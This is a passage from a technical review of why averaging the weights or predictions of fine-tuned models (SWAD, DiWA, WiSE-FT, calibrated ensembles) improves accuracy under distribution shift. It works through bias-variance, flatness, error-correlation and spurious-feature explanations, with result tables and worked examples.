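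The best earlier method, *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), averages the weights from many steps of a single run. DiWA with 60 models reached an average accuracy of 68.0, against 66.9 for SWAD. The table shows where the improvement comes from. A "trained" head is fitted to the frozen pretrained features before fine-tuning begins, and all the runs then share it.

| Method | Starting head | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
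|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD, one run | random | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| Weight average of 60 runs | random | 89.0 | 79.4 | 71.6 | 49.0 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
| Best single model of 20 runs | trained | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Moving average of one run | trained | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Prediction average of 20 runs | trained | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
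| Weight average of 20 runs | trained | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Weight average of 60 runs | trained | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

With random starting heads, averaging 60 runs beat SWAD by only 0.2 points. Most of the 1.1-point lead depends on the trained head, which SWAD did not have. The fairer test of diversity compares methods with the same head, and there averaging 60 separate runs beat a moving average along one run by 0.9 points. The 60 models also trained on three different splits of the data, which is another source of diversity. Ramé and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the 60-run experiment, so its results have no error bars.

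Across these datasets, the gain from averaging does not follow the amount of diversity shift. With the trained head, the 60-run average beat the best single model by 3.4 points on OfficeHome, where Ye and colleagues estimated a diversity shift of only 0.17, and by 1.5 points on TerraIncognita, where they estimated 0.92. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because Proposition 3 compares training sets for a fixed test set, and the datasets differ in many other ways. Still, the DomainBed results give much stronger support to the general claim that averaging reduces variance than to the specific claim that diversity shift determines how large the variance is.

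### The failure on ColoredMNIST

The theory also implies that averaging should not help when all the runs make the same mistake, because the error is then nearly all bias. This happens if every run learns that red digits belong to one class and the colours then swap.

Ramé and colleagues tested this on ColoredMNIST with a small convolutional network. The dataset has three domains, in which colour and label have a correlation of +90%, +80% or −90%, and each serves in turn as the test set. On the −90% domain, a single model selected on training-domain data scored 10.3%, an average of 20 models' weights scored 10.6%, and an average of their predictions scored 9.9%. A model that used only colour would score about 10%. The runs had evidently all learned to rely on colour, so averaging could correct almost nothing.

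Averaging weights also lowered accuracy on the +90% domain, from 71.5% to 69.1%. The bias and variance terms cannot explain a loss relative to a typical run. Averaging predictions instead scored 71.0%, so the locality condition probably failed. In a second comparison by Ramé and colleagues, the single model had the advantage of being selected using test-domain data, while the uniform average involved no selection. On the reversed domain, the single model scored 21.5% and the average scored 10.6%.

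Averaging can still help under correlation shift. In the formula, it leaves the bias unchanged but can still reduce the variance. Ye and colleagues estimated that correlation shift dominates in ImageNet-R (0.21, against 0.06 for diversity shift) and in ImageNet-V2 (0.49 against 0.01). Yet Cha and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.7 to 38.8 with SWAD, and the WiSE-FT mixture beat both its endpoints on both datasets. ColoredMNIST is also an extreme case because it has a single dominant cue, whereas Lin and colleagues' explanation requires models that rely on different cues.

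### Flat regions of the loss

Cha and colleagues explained SWAD's success differently. A trained network is in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, and in a sharp one if they raise it a lot. A change of distribution shifts the loss surface somewhat, and weights in a flat region are more likely to still have a low loss afterwards than weights in a sharp one. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region, so the average of weights from along the training path should be nearer the middle.

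SWAD averages the weights after every training step, beginning when the validation loss first stops improving and ending when it has clearly started to rise. To measure flatness, Cha and colleagues perturbed the weights in 100 random directions and recorded the average rise in loss. On PACS, SWAD's solutions were the flattest of all the methods they compared. They also proved a bound of the form

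error on a new domain < worst training loss within distance γ of the weights + ½ × distance between the domains + a sampling term.

A flat solution keeps the first term on the right small. The proof assumes that an input has the same label in every domain, so it does not cover changes in labelling. Cha and colleagues point out that the sampling term goes to infinity as γ approaches zero, which it should not do, and attribute this to a loose step in the proof.

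One of the three objections Ramé and colleagues raise is that the bound does not connect flatness to the shift. The flatness term and the distance between domains are added together, so extra flatness lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent. The bound therefore cannot explain why averaging should be especially useful on shifted data.

Ramé and colleagues' next objection to the flatness explanation is based on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a model to minimise the worst loss near its current weights. If flatness were what mattered, SAM should do as well as averaging. On OfficeHome, SAM's solutions were about as flat as those of a moving average, yet less accurate on the held-out domain. In Cha and colleagues' DomainBed results, SAM averaged 64.5 and SWAD 66.9, but they had found SWAD's solutions flatter than SAM's on PACS. The two teams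 used different datasets and measures of flatness (Ramé and colleagues used the trace of the matrix of second derivatives), so the objection depends partly on how one defines flatness.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that adding SAM to a moving average made the solutions flatter still but did not improve accuracy on shifted data. On DomainBed, SWAD scored 66.9 with ordinary training and 65.5 with SAM. On the OfficeHome art images, DiWA's weight average of 20 runs scored 67.3 with ordinary training and 66.7 when each run used SAM. Ramé and colleagues found that checkpoints from a SAM run were less diverse than those from an ordinary run, which would explain the loss. Cha and colleagues had already suggested much the same reason for their SWAD result.

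Later theory has tried to supply the missing link between flatness and distribution shift. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, relate sharpness to how well a model tolerates changes in the data, and obtain a tighter bound than one that ignores this tolerance. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) extends the idea to data augmentation and supports it with experiments on datasets including PACS and OfficeHome. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) gives a similar result for generative models. These papers address the complaint about the bound, but they do not explain why making an average flatter with SAM should make it less accurate.

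For fine-tuned CLIP models, the evidence is mostly against the flatness explanation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports rank correlations between sharpness and error for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, using twelve versions of the sharpness measure. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, 44 of the 48 correlations were negative, the lowest being −0.67, so sharper models tended to make fewer errors. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) examined mixtures of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP weights and found that overall sharpness did not track their accuracy on shifted data. Sharpness measured layer by layer tracked it better, so a more refined version of the flatness explanation could still be correct.

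A result about language models suggests that variance and curvature may both belong in the explanation. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of a base model on nine different subjects, then merged k of them at a time. Across 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the average loss closely followed

L∞ + A/(k + b),

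where b is a small constant, with most of the improvement coming from the first five or six models. Apart from b, this has the same form as the rearranged decomposition, a fixed part plus a part that shrinks in proportion to the number of models.

Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for A. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the weight changes that fine-tuning produces, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The average of k independent changes has covariance Σ/k. In a second-order approximation, this scatter adds ½Tr(HΣ)/k to the expected loss, so A = ½Tr(HΣ) for a plain average. The gain therefore depends on both how much the weights scatter and how sharply the loss curves in those directions. If the loss is flat in those directions, averaging does not lower it, however widely the weights scatter.

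This may help explain the results with SAM. Averaging has less to remove when solutions are flatter or checkpoints are more similar. In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, SAM changed both at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

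## When a mixture of two unlike models beats both

A formula for exactly two models gives the condition under which a mixture of a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version beats both. The decomposition for many runs does not apply to this pair because the two models learned from different data and have different biases.

### The error of the mixture

Treat the correct answer and the predictions as single numbers again. On a given input, let e0 be the zero-shot model's error (its prediction minus the correct answer) and e1 the fine-tuned model's error. If we average the predictions and give the fine-tuned model a share of α, the mixture's error on that input is (1−α)e0 + αe1. Squaring this and averaging over the test data gives

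mixture's error = (1−α)²A + α²B + 2α(1−α)C.

A is the mean of e0², B is the mean of e1², and C is the mean of the product e0e1. C is large and positive when the models tend to err in the same direction on the same inputs, and negative when they tend to err in opposite directions. The formula is exact for averaged predictions, but for averaged weights it is only as accurate as the locality assumption.

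At α = 0 the slope of this curve is 2(C − A), so adding a little of the fine-tuned model lowers the error exactly when C is below A. At α = 1 the slope is 2(B − C), so adding a little of the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one helps exactly when C is below B. When both conditions hold, the error falls at one end of the path and rises at the other. Its minimum lies between them, at

α* = (A − C)/(A + B − 2C).

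Suppose A = 0.40, B = 0.50 and C = 0.20. Then α* = 0.20/0.50 = 0.4, and the mixture's error is 0.144 + 0.080 + 0.096 = 0.32, well below both 0.40 and 0.50. Every α between 0 and 0.8 beats the zero-shot model. If C were 0.42, which is greater than A, every mixture would do worse than the zero-shot model. For example, an equal mixture would have an error of 0.435.

A mixture can beat both models even when their errors are correlated. The correlation, C/√(AB), must be below the square root of the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. With errors of 0.40 and 0.50, the limit is about 0.89. If one model has four times the error of the other, the limit drops to 0.5, so the weaker model can still improve the stronger one, but only if their mistakes differ enough to keep the correlation below that.

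C also includes bias, which averaging many similar runs cannot remove. Suppose the zero-shot model's predictions are always 0.3 too high and the fine-tuned model's are always 0.3 too low. Then A = B = 0.09 and C = −0.09, so an equal mixture has no error.

### Forecasts and ambiguity

The formula comes from economic forecasting. In 1969 Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights. They reported, in a summary reprinted in *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), that the combination can have a lower mean squared error than either original set. They worked with unbiased forecasts, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), so A and B were error variances and C was a covariance. The same algebra applies to biased models if A and B are mean squared errors and C is the mean product of the two models'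 errors.

In practice, an estimated α* often does worse than a simple average. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes this repeated finding in forecasting as the "forecast combination puzzle". The usual explanation, set out in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), is that uncertainty in the estimated weights adds variance to the combined forecast. In the two-model formula, missing α* by δ raises the error by δ²(A + B − 2C). In the first example, an equal mixture misses by 0.1, which raises the error by only 0.005. This may partly explain why α = 0.5 works well in so many WiSE-FT experiments. Wortsman and colleagues recommend that value when nothing is known about the target data.

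Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), brought a closely related result to neural networks. For two models it reads

mixture's error = (1−α)A + αB − α(1−α)D,

where D is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions and equals A + B − 2C. The first two terms are the weighted mean of the models' errors. Krogh and Vedelsby named the last term the ambiguity. It measures only how much the models disagree, so we can estimate it without knowing the correct answers.

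In this form, some mixture beats both models exactly when D exceeds the difference between A and B. In the first example, D is 0.50 and the difference is 0.10. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a model can be so poor, or its errors so similar to the others', that its best weight is zero.

Making models disagree more does not always improve their average, because it can also make the individual models worse. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples, and withheld a different 40 examples from each network to make them disagree more. The average of the five did about as well as when every network saw all the data. In other versions of the experiment, withholding data sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

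### What a convex loss guarantees

Ambiguity is never negative, so the averaged prediction's squared error is at most the weighted mean of the two models' squared errors. The same bound holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. But the weighted mean is never lower than the smaller of the two losses, so the bound does not guarantee that a mixture beats the better model.

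Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct category. If one model assigns 0.9 and the other 0.5, averaging their probabilities gives 0.7. The loss at 0.7 is 0.36, which is better than the two models' mean loss of 0.40 but much worse than the better model's 0.11.

Averaging two models' probabilities can never beat the better model's cross-entropy on a single image, because the average of two probabilities cannot exceed the larger one. The mixture can beat both models across a set of images only if each model is better than the other on some of them. Suppose one model gives the correct categories of two images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.9. Each model has a mean cross-entropy of 0.86. The mixture gives both correct categories a probability of 0.55, which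 lowers the mean cross-entropy to 0.60.

The ambiguity formula also has an exact counterpart for cross-entropy. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives one for a family of losses, each with its own rule for combining predictions. For cross-entropy, the rule is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescale them to sum to one. This is equivalent to averaging the models' scores before turning them into probabilities, which WiSE-FT approximates. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (Narayanan, 2013) gives an approximate version for any twice-differentiable loss.

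### From squared error to accuracy

The WiSE-FT results measure accuracy, which is neither convex nor smooth. A prediction counts as right or wrong, and a small change in the scores can flip it. An average can therefore be less accurate than both models.

In a task with two categories, a model's lead on an image is the correct category's score minus the other's. Suppose the zero-shot model's leads on three images are +1, +1 and −1, and the fine-tuned model's are −3, −3 and +0.5. The zero-shot model gets two images right and the fine-tuned model gets one, but their equal average has leads of −1, −1 and −0.25, so it gets all three wrong. Now suppose one model has leads of +3 and −1 on two images, and the other has −1 and +3. Each gets one image right, but their average has a lead of +1 on both, so it gets both right. When the models disagree about an image, the average is right only if the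 correct model's lead is larger than the other model's deficit.

If both models score the same category highest, that category also has the highest average score. Averaging predictions can therefore change the answer only where the models disagree.

Averaging weights does not follow this rule exactly. Lin and colleagues found that, in every dataset, about 0.5% of the test images were ones that both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models classified correctly but the mixture got wrong. Exact score averaging would never produce these errors, so some of the mixture's behaviour must come from the network's nonlinearity.

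### Disagreement and margins in WiSE-FT

Wortsman and colleagues measured how the two models complement each other in the version of WiSE-FT that fine-tunes only the head, where averaging weights is equivalent to averaging predictions. Their main measure, prediction diversity, is the fraction of images on which exactly one of the two models is right. They found that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models make diverse predictions on both reference and shifted data, although they share an image encoder.

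They then looked at which model's answer the equal mixture gives when the two models disagree. They say that this model overrides the other. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model overrode the zero-shot model more often than the reverse. On the shifted datasets, the zero-shot model overrode the fine-tuned one more often, except on ImageNet-V2, which its makers designed to resemble ImageNet closely.

The mixture likely beats both models because their margins differ. A model's margin is the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. The fine-tuned model had the larger average margin on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model generally had the larger one on shifted data. An equal average of their scores therefore gives more influence to whichever model is stronger on the data at hand, without anyone having to identify the distribution.

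These measurements fit the explanation but do not establish it. The override count includes wrong answers that prevailed as well as correct ones, and an average margin over all images does not show which model has the larger margin on the images where they disagree. The results also cover only the head. Lin and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned networks were far too confident on shifted data, so their wrong answers often prevailed.

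Lin and colleagues also tested complementarity directly. On the images that exactly one model classified correctly, they compared the mixture with whichever model did better on that group. If the mixture's advantage came from choosing the right model in each disagreement, it should have done better than that model. On some shifted datasets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, it did worse. Its overall lead on those datasets came from images that both original models had misclassified. Averaging predictions can correct such images if the two models choose different wrong categories, but one model being right where the other is wrong cannot explain these corrections.

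### Other unlike pairs

If averaging helps because the two models make different errors, the second model doesn't have to be fine-tuned from the first. Wortsman and colleagues tested this by averaging zero-shot CLIP's outputs with those of two EfficientNets, image classifiers with a different design that were trained independently of CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on the five shifted datasets, where zero-shot CLIP alone scores 73.4. The last column is calculated from the others.

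| Model mixed with zero-shot CLIP | What is averaged | Second model alone | Equal mixture | Lead over better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with fine-tuned head | weights or outputs | 72.6 | 75.9 | +2.5 |
| Fully fine-tuned CLIP | weights | 68.6 | 76.9 | +3.5 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | outputs | 62.3 | 75.9 | +2.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | outputs | 71.5 | 78.8 | +5.4 |

EfficientNet-B6 is 11.1 points less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the shifted data, but mixing it with CLIP raises accuracy by 2.5 points over CLIP alone. The mixture beats both models on each of the five datasets. Mixing in the stronger EfficientNet-L2 gives a larger lead than mixing in fully fine-tuned CLIP. The gain therefore doesn't require the models to share a starting point, though averaging their weights does.

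*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested a wider range of unlike pairs. Each pair had a "standard" model, which was usually better on reference data, and a "robust" model, which was better on shifted data. For ImageNet, the standard model was a fine-tuned CLIP and the robust model was the zero-shot CLIP. The paper's theory assumes that the two models' outputs are independent once the correct category is known. If the categories are also equally common and each model's probabilities are accurate, the best way to combine the models is to multiply their probabilities, which amounts to adding their scores.

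They show that, on shifted data, the combination is at least as accurate as both models if the cues that the standard model relies on are missing or weaker. If those cues now point to the wrong category, the combination's accuracy falls between that of the two models.

The experiments largely matched these predictions. Kumar and colleagues first rescaled each model's scores so that its confidence matched its accuracy on reference data, then averaged the probabilities. Across eleven natural shifts, the standard models averaged 65.2% accuracy, the robust models 72.3% and the combinations 74.5%. The combination matched or beat both models on ten of the eleven shifts.

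On each of three other datasets, whose designers had deliberately reversed a misleading cue, the combination was more accurate than the standard model but less accurate than the robust one. Its accuracy averaged about 75%, compared with roughly 83% for the robust models and 61% for the standard ones. Kumar and colleagues also found that pairing a standard model with a robust one worked better than pairing two of the same kind, which suggests that the benefit comes from the difference between the models and not merely from having two of them.

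The independence assumption is doubtful for WiSE-FT because the fine-tuned model starts out as the zero-shot model. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, also begin by assuming independent errors, which sets C to zero and gives α* = A/(A + B). They acknowledge that the errors are generally correlated and derive the full formula with C in an appendix.

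One method chooses the mixing weight α separately for each image. It first collects the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model does not. For each new image, it measures how close the image's features are to those of the collected images, and gives the fine-tuned model a larger share the closer they are.

As this distance grows, the fine-tuned model's accuracy falls steadily relative to the zero-shot model's. The closest test images mostly show closely related species, such as kinds of newt, and the most distant ones include tattoos, cartoons and sketches. Zhu and colleagues also estimated α* from the models' actual errors, including the correlations between them, and found that it too fell with distance.

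With the CLIP ViT-B/16 model, choosing α for each image gave 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 61.8% on the shifted datasets. Averaging outputs with a single α, chosen on ImageNet validation data, gave 82.2% and 60.2%. The single α that worked best on the shifted datasets also reached 61.8% there, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy to 78.6%. Choosing α for each image therefore matched the best shifted accuracy of a single α without the loss on ImageNet.

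Zhu and colleagues also tried switching between the models, using the fine-tuned one for images that a detector judged similar to the training data and the zero-shot one for the rest. With the best of five detectors, switching reached only 58.4% on shifted data, the same as the zero-shot model alone. Switching discards one model's prediction for each image, losing information that mixing the predictions used.

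### What low error correlation leaves unexplained

The main objection to this account is that it is close to circular. For an equal mixture of predictions, rearranging the formula gives

C = 2 × mixture's error − (A + B)/2.

Once we know the two models' errors, we can compute C from the mixture's error, and vice versa. So saying that the mixture does well because the errors have a low correlation only restates that it does well. To explain the gain, we would have to predict C from something else, such as the models' training data or the cues they use.

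A network with averaged weights need not behave like an average of predictions, so the formula's claim about weight averaging has to be tested. In Zhu and colleagues' results for the fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16, the zero-shot model scored 58.4% on the shifted datasets, the best average of outputs 61.8% and the best average of weights 63.5%, with α chosen using the test results in both cases. Averaging predictions is therefore enough to produce an interior peak in a full network, and its gain over the zero-shot model is about two-thirds of the gain from averaging weights. The comparison is imperfect because they averaged probabilities instead of scores.

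Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts which shifts will prevent a gain, and Zhu and colleagues' distance measure helps predict which images each model will get wrong. Both add something to the algebra, but neither explains why a fine-tuned model's errors differ so much from those of the model it started from.

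## Diverse spurious features and errors that cancel

Lin and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model's errors differ so much from those of the model it started from because the two models rely partly on different cues. When the data shift, a cue that used to appear with one category appears with another, which biases any model that uses it toward the wrong answer. Models with different cues are biased toward different wrong answers, so averaging dilutes each mistake while the evidence for the right answer adds up.

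### Images that both models get wrong

The account started from the puzzling finding that WiSE-FT's mixture of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models correctly classifies many images that both original models get wrong. Lin and colleagues found this by sorting the test images of ImageNet and its five shifted variants into eight groups, according to whether each of the three models classified them correctly. Images that only the mixture got right, which they call FalseFalseTrue, were much more common than images that only the mixture got wrong, especially on shifted data.

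Lin and colleagues subtract the reverse cases (about 0.5% of every dataset) to allow for accidental corrections. They plot the resulting net rates without giving the numbers, but their text implies that the rate on ImageNet-R was above 1.1% of images, because it exceeded the mixture's 1.1-point lead over the better endpoint (78.7 against 77.6 for CLIP ViT-B/16). The subtraction assumes that accidents are equally common in both directions. That may not hold on hard datasets, where more images start out misclassified, so a few of the remaining corrections could still be accidental.

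Their illustration is a task with three categories: dogs, cows and camels. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, a cue whose link to the label holds on all the data considered. Background and fur are spurious features. In the training data, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows are dotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model learns shape and background, and the other learns shape and fur. Both do perfectly on the training data. Given a brown dog on grass, they produce these scores:

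| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The grass pulls one model toward "cow" and the brown fur pulls the other toward "camel". Both are wrong, but their average is right.

The correction works only because the wrong answers differ. With a dotted dog on grass, both models would produce the scores (0.4, 0.6, 0), and their average would be the same. The correction also requires at least three categories, because two wrong models in a two-category task must give the same answer, and exact score averaging cannot change it.

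### Counting the cues

Lin and colleagues turn the illustration into a model that can be solved by counting. Each image has several invariant and several spurious features. In the reference data, every feature points to the correct category. In the shifted data, the invariant features still do, but each spurious feature has an independent probability p of being reassigned to one of the three categories at random. A spurious feature therefore points to the correct category with probability 1 − 2p/3 and to each wrong one with probability p/3. Each trained model uses some subset of the features. Apart from a little noise, the model's score for a category is the number of those features that point to that category.

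Suppose each model uses two invariant and three spurious features, and the models have no features in common. Their average then uses four invariant and six spurious features. Let q = p/3, and consider an image of a dog. The table lists every way the dog class can lose or tie, and each probability also covers the same case with cow and camel swapped.

| Model | Where the spurious features point | Scores (dog, cow, camel) | Result | Probability |
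|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 3 cow | 2, 3, 0 | wrong | 2q³ |
| Single | 2 cow, 1 camel | 2, 2, 1 | tie | 6q³ |
| Average | 6 cow | 4, 6, 0 | wrong | 2q⁶ |
| Average | 5 cow, 1 camel | 4, 5, 1 | wrong | 12q⁶ |
| Average | 5 cow, 1 dog | 5, 5, 0 | tie | 12q⁵(1 − 2q) |
| Average | 4 cow, 2 camel | 4, 4, 2 | tie | 30q⁶ |

If half of the ties are broken correctly, a single model's error is 2q³ + 3q³ = 5p³/27, and the average's error is 6q⁵ + 17q⁶ = 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729. At p = 0.9, these errors are 13.5% and 2.7%.

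The paper's main text gives the single model's error as p³/9, but its appendix derives 5p³/27. The simulation supports the appendix. At p = 0.9, single models had 86.6% accuracy, close to the 86.5% implied by 5p³/27 and well below the 91.9% implied by p³/9. The average has the lower error under either formula.

FalseFalseTrue cases occur in this theoretical model, for example when one model's spurious features all point to "cow" and the other's all point to "camel", but they contribute little to the gain from averaging. The two models' errors are independent, so at p = 0.9 both are wrong only 0.135² = 1.8% of the time, while averaging raises accuracy by 10.8 points. At least five-sixths of the gain must come from cases where only one model was wrong. On ImageNet-R, by contrast, FalseFalseTrue images more than accounted for the gain.

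Two differences probably contribute to this mismatch. With 1,000 categories, two wrong models have far more ways to disagree. The counting model also assumes that both models are equally confident, but the fine-tuned CLIP model is overconfident on shifted data, and its wrong predictions often override the zero-shot model's. Lin and colleagues' BANG method is designed to reduce this problem.

### The general formula

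For larger numbers of features, we can compare the correct category's average lead with its random variation. One spurious feature adds, on average, 1 − 2p/3 to the score of the correct category and p/3 to that of a given wrong one, a difference of 1 − p. With n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, the average lead is n_v + (1−p)n_s. Only the spurious features vary, so the spread of the lead grows with √n_s. For a given p, Lin and colleagues' approximate accuracy is an increasing function of

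t = [n_v + (1−p)n_s] / √n_s.

Averaging two models of equal size with no features in common doubles the lead but multiplies the spread by only √2, so t rises by a factor of √2.

Adding spurious features to a single model can make it worse, even though the paper's title credits the improvement to more diverse spurious features. At p = 0.9, a model with two invariant and three spurious features has t = 1.33. Adding three more spurious features lowers t to 1.06, while averaging the original model with another that also has two invariant and three spurious features raises t to 1.88. The average has the same ratio of invariant to spurious features as each of its members, but it spreads the spurious influence over six features instead of three.

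So the second model must have some invariant features of its own for averaging to help. For example, a model with five invariant and 20 spurious features has t = 1.57 at p = 0.9. Averaging it with a model that has 20 other spurious features and no invariant ones lowers t to 1.42. If the second model also has one invariant feature, t is 1.58, very slightly higher than for the first model alone.

Lin and colleagues also give a numerical example to represent WiSE-FT. The zero-shot model has two invariant and four spurious features, and the fine-tuned model has one invariant and six spurious features. The models share no features, and p = 0.9. The formula gives t = 1.20 for the zero-shot model, 0.65 for the fine-tuned model (the paper prints 0.97) and 1.27 for the mixture. The approximation is rough with so few features, but counting the cases gives exact accuracies. With ties split evenly, these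 are 84.3% for the zero-shot model, 65.0% for the fine-tuned model and 87.7% for the mixture. The mixture therefore beats both models, as CLIP mixtures do on shifted data.

In the theory, every cue is reliable on reference data and the training set is unlimited, so all the models are almost perfect there. The theory therefore cannot explain the mixture's small lead on ImageNet itself, which was 0.4 points for CLIP ViT-B/16 (81.7 against 81.3).

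### Shared features count four times or twice

Weight averaging sometimes beats prediction averaging on shifted data, although it is supposed to only approximate prediction averaging. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the features the two models share.

In this analysis, a feature affects the score only if the encoder extracts it and the head uses it, so its influence is a product of two numbers. Suppose both models use a feature, with a value of 1 in both the encoder and the head. Adding the two models' predictions gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Adding their weights first gives (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4. A feature that only one model uses gets 1 × 1 = 1 either way. Shared features therefore count four times as much as unshared ones in a weight average, and twice as much in a prediction average.

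This helps if the shared features are mostly invariant and hurts if they are mostly spurious. In one simulation, two models each had five invariant and 20 spurious features. They shared four of the invariant features but only one of the spurious ones. At p = 0.9, each model alone scored about 94%, while averaging their predictions gave 98.9% and averaging their weights gave 99.9%.

Lin and colleagues also state a general condition for weight averaging to win. Let ρ_v be the fraction of a model's invariant features that the other model shares, and ρ_s the same fraction for spurious features. Their condition is ρ_v/ρ_s > 3(1−p)n_s/n_v. However, when the overlaps are small, their accuracy formulas imply something stricter, roughly

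ρ_v/ρ_s > 3 + 2(1−p)n_s/n_v.

For example, suppose each model has 10 invariant and 20 spurious features, with 10% of each kind shared and p = 0.9. The stated condition holds, since 1 is greater than 0.6, but t is 3.20 for the weight average and 3.62 for the prediction average. Weight averaging has the advantage only if the models share invariant features at more than three times the rate of spurious ones.

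They conjecture that this is common in practice because there are few invariant features, so most models learn the same ones, and so many spurious features that two models seldom learn the same subset. They first tested this by averaging zero-shot CLIP with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Weight averaging did better than prediction averaging on the ImageNet variants, but not on four unrelated tasks (recognising scenes, car models, textures and dishes), for which fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught few invariant features. This fits the conjecture, though nobody counted the shared features, and the two groups of tasks differ in many other ways.

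The explanation also fits averages of several fine-tuned models better than it fits WiSE-FT. To connect it to real networks, Lin and colleagues expand a two-layer network around its pretrained weights. Weight and prediction averages then differ only in a term that multiplies the change in one layer by the change in the other, and "features" in the simple model correspond to those changes. But the zero-shot model is the pretrained network, so its changes are zero and it has no features of this kind in common with the fine-tuned model. For a WiSE-FT mixture, the term has a coefficient of α² in the weight average and α in the prediction average, or a quarter and a half at α = 0.5. Whether reducing the term helps depends on what fine-tuning put in it, which can't be determined by counting shared features.

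### Thirty-two colours and one

Lin and colleagues tested the central claim on MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches added to each image. Every patch has its own code that assigns a colour to each of the ten digits. In the training data, all 32 patches match the digit. In the test data, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability p. Lin and colleagues trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights, averaged each pair's predictions, and repeated this 20 times.

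At p = 0.70, the two networks scored 71.05% and 71.77%, and their average scored 78.64%. Lin and colleagues also blacked out one patch at a time to see how much the predictions changed. Each network relied on a different subset of the patches, and the average relied on more of them than either network did.

The control is SingleColorMNIST, in which all 32 patches have the same colour and so form a single cue. The table gives percent accuracy from another set of runs for averages of up to 16 networks.

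| Dataset | p | 1 network | 2 networks | 4 networks | 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.70 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.80 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 64.9 |
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.90 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| SingleColorMNIST | 0.70 | 37.4 | 37.3 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| SingleColorMNIST | 0.80 | 27.9 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| SingleColorMNIST | 0.90 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

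Averaging helps only when there are many cues. The networks in the control seem to have ignored the digits' shapes, since their accuracies almost exactly match how often colour alone gives the right digit. With ten colours, a single colour still matches the digit with probability 1 − 0.9p, which is 37% at p = 0.70, 28% at 0.80 and 19% at 0.90. Every network had learned the same cue, so they all made the same mistakes.

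These results also help reconcile the theory with the claim that averaging cannot fix correlation shift. Ramé and colleagues based that claim partly on ColoredMNIST, which also has a single colour cue. Each patch in MultiColorMNIST undergoes correlation shift as well, since the same colours appear in training and testing but their link to the label changes. However, the combination of patches undergoes something closer to diversity shift. The training images contain only ten colour combinations, one per digit, and at p = 0.70 nearly every test image has a combination absent from training. Networks that agree on the ten familiar combinations can disagree on a new one, and averaging can reduce that disagreement.

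If a network picks up different cues in different training runs, the differences add to the variance in the bias-variance decomposition, and averaging reduces that variance. If it picks up the same cues in every run, as in SingleColorMNIST, the resulting error is bias.

Lin and colleagues averaged only predictions in these experiments, because they had no suitable pretrained model from which to start all the networks. The results therefore support the claim about diverse cues, but they do not test whether such cues also help when weights are averaged.

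### How the links break

The theory assumes that spurious links break independently, but many real shifts affect several cues at once. A pencil sketch of a lemon, for example, lacks the fruit's colour, surface texture and usual background.

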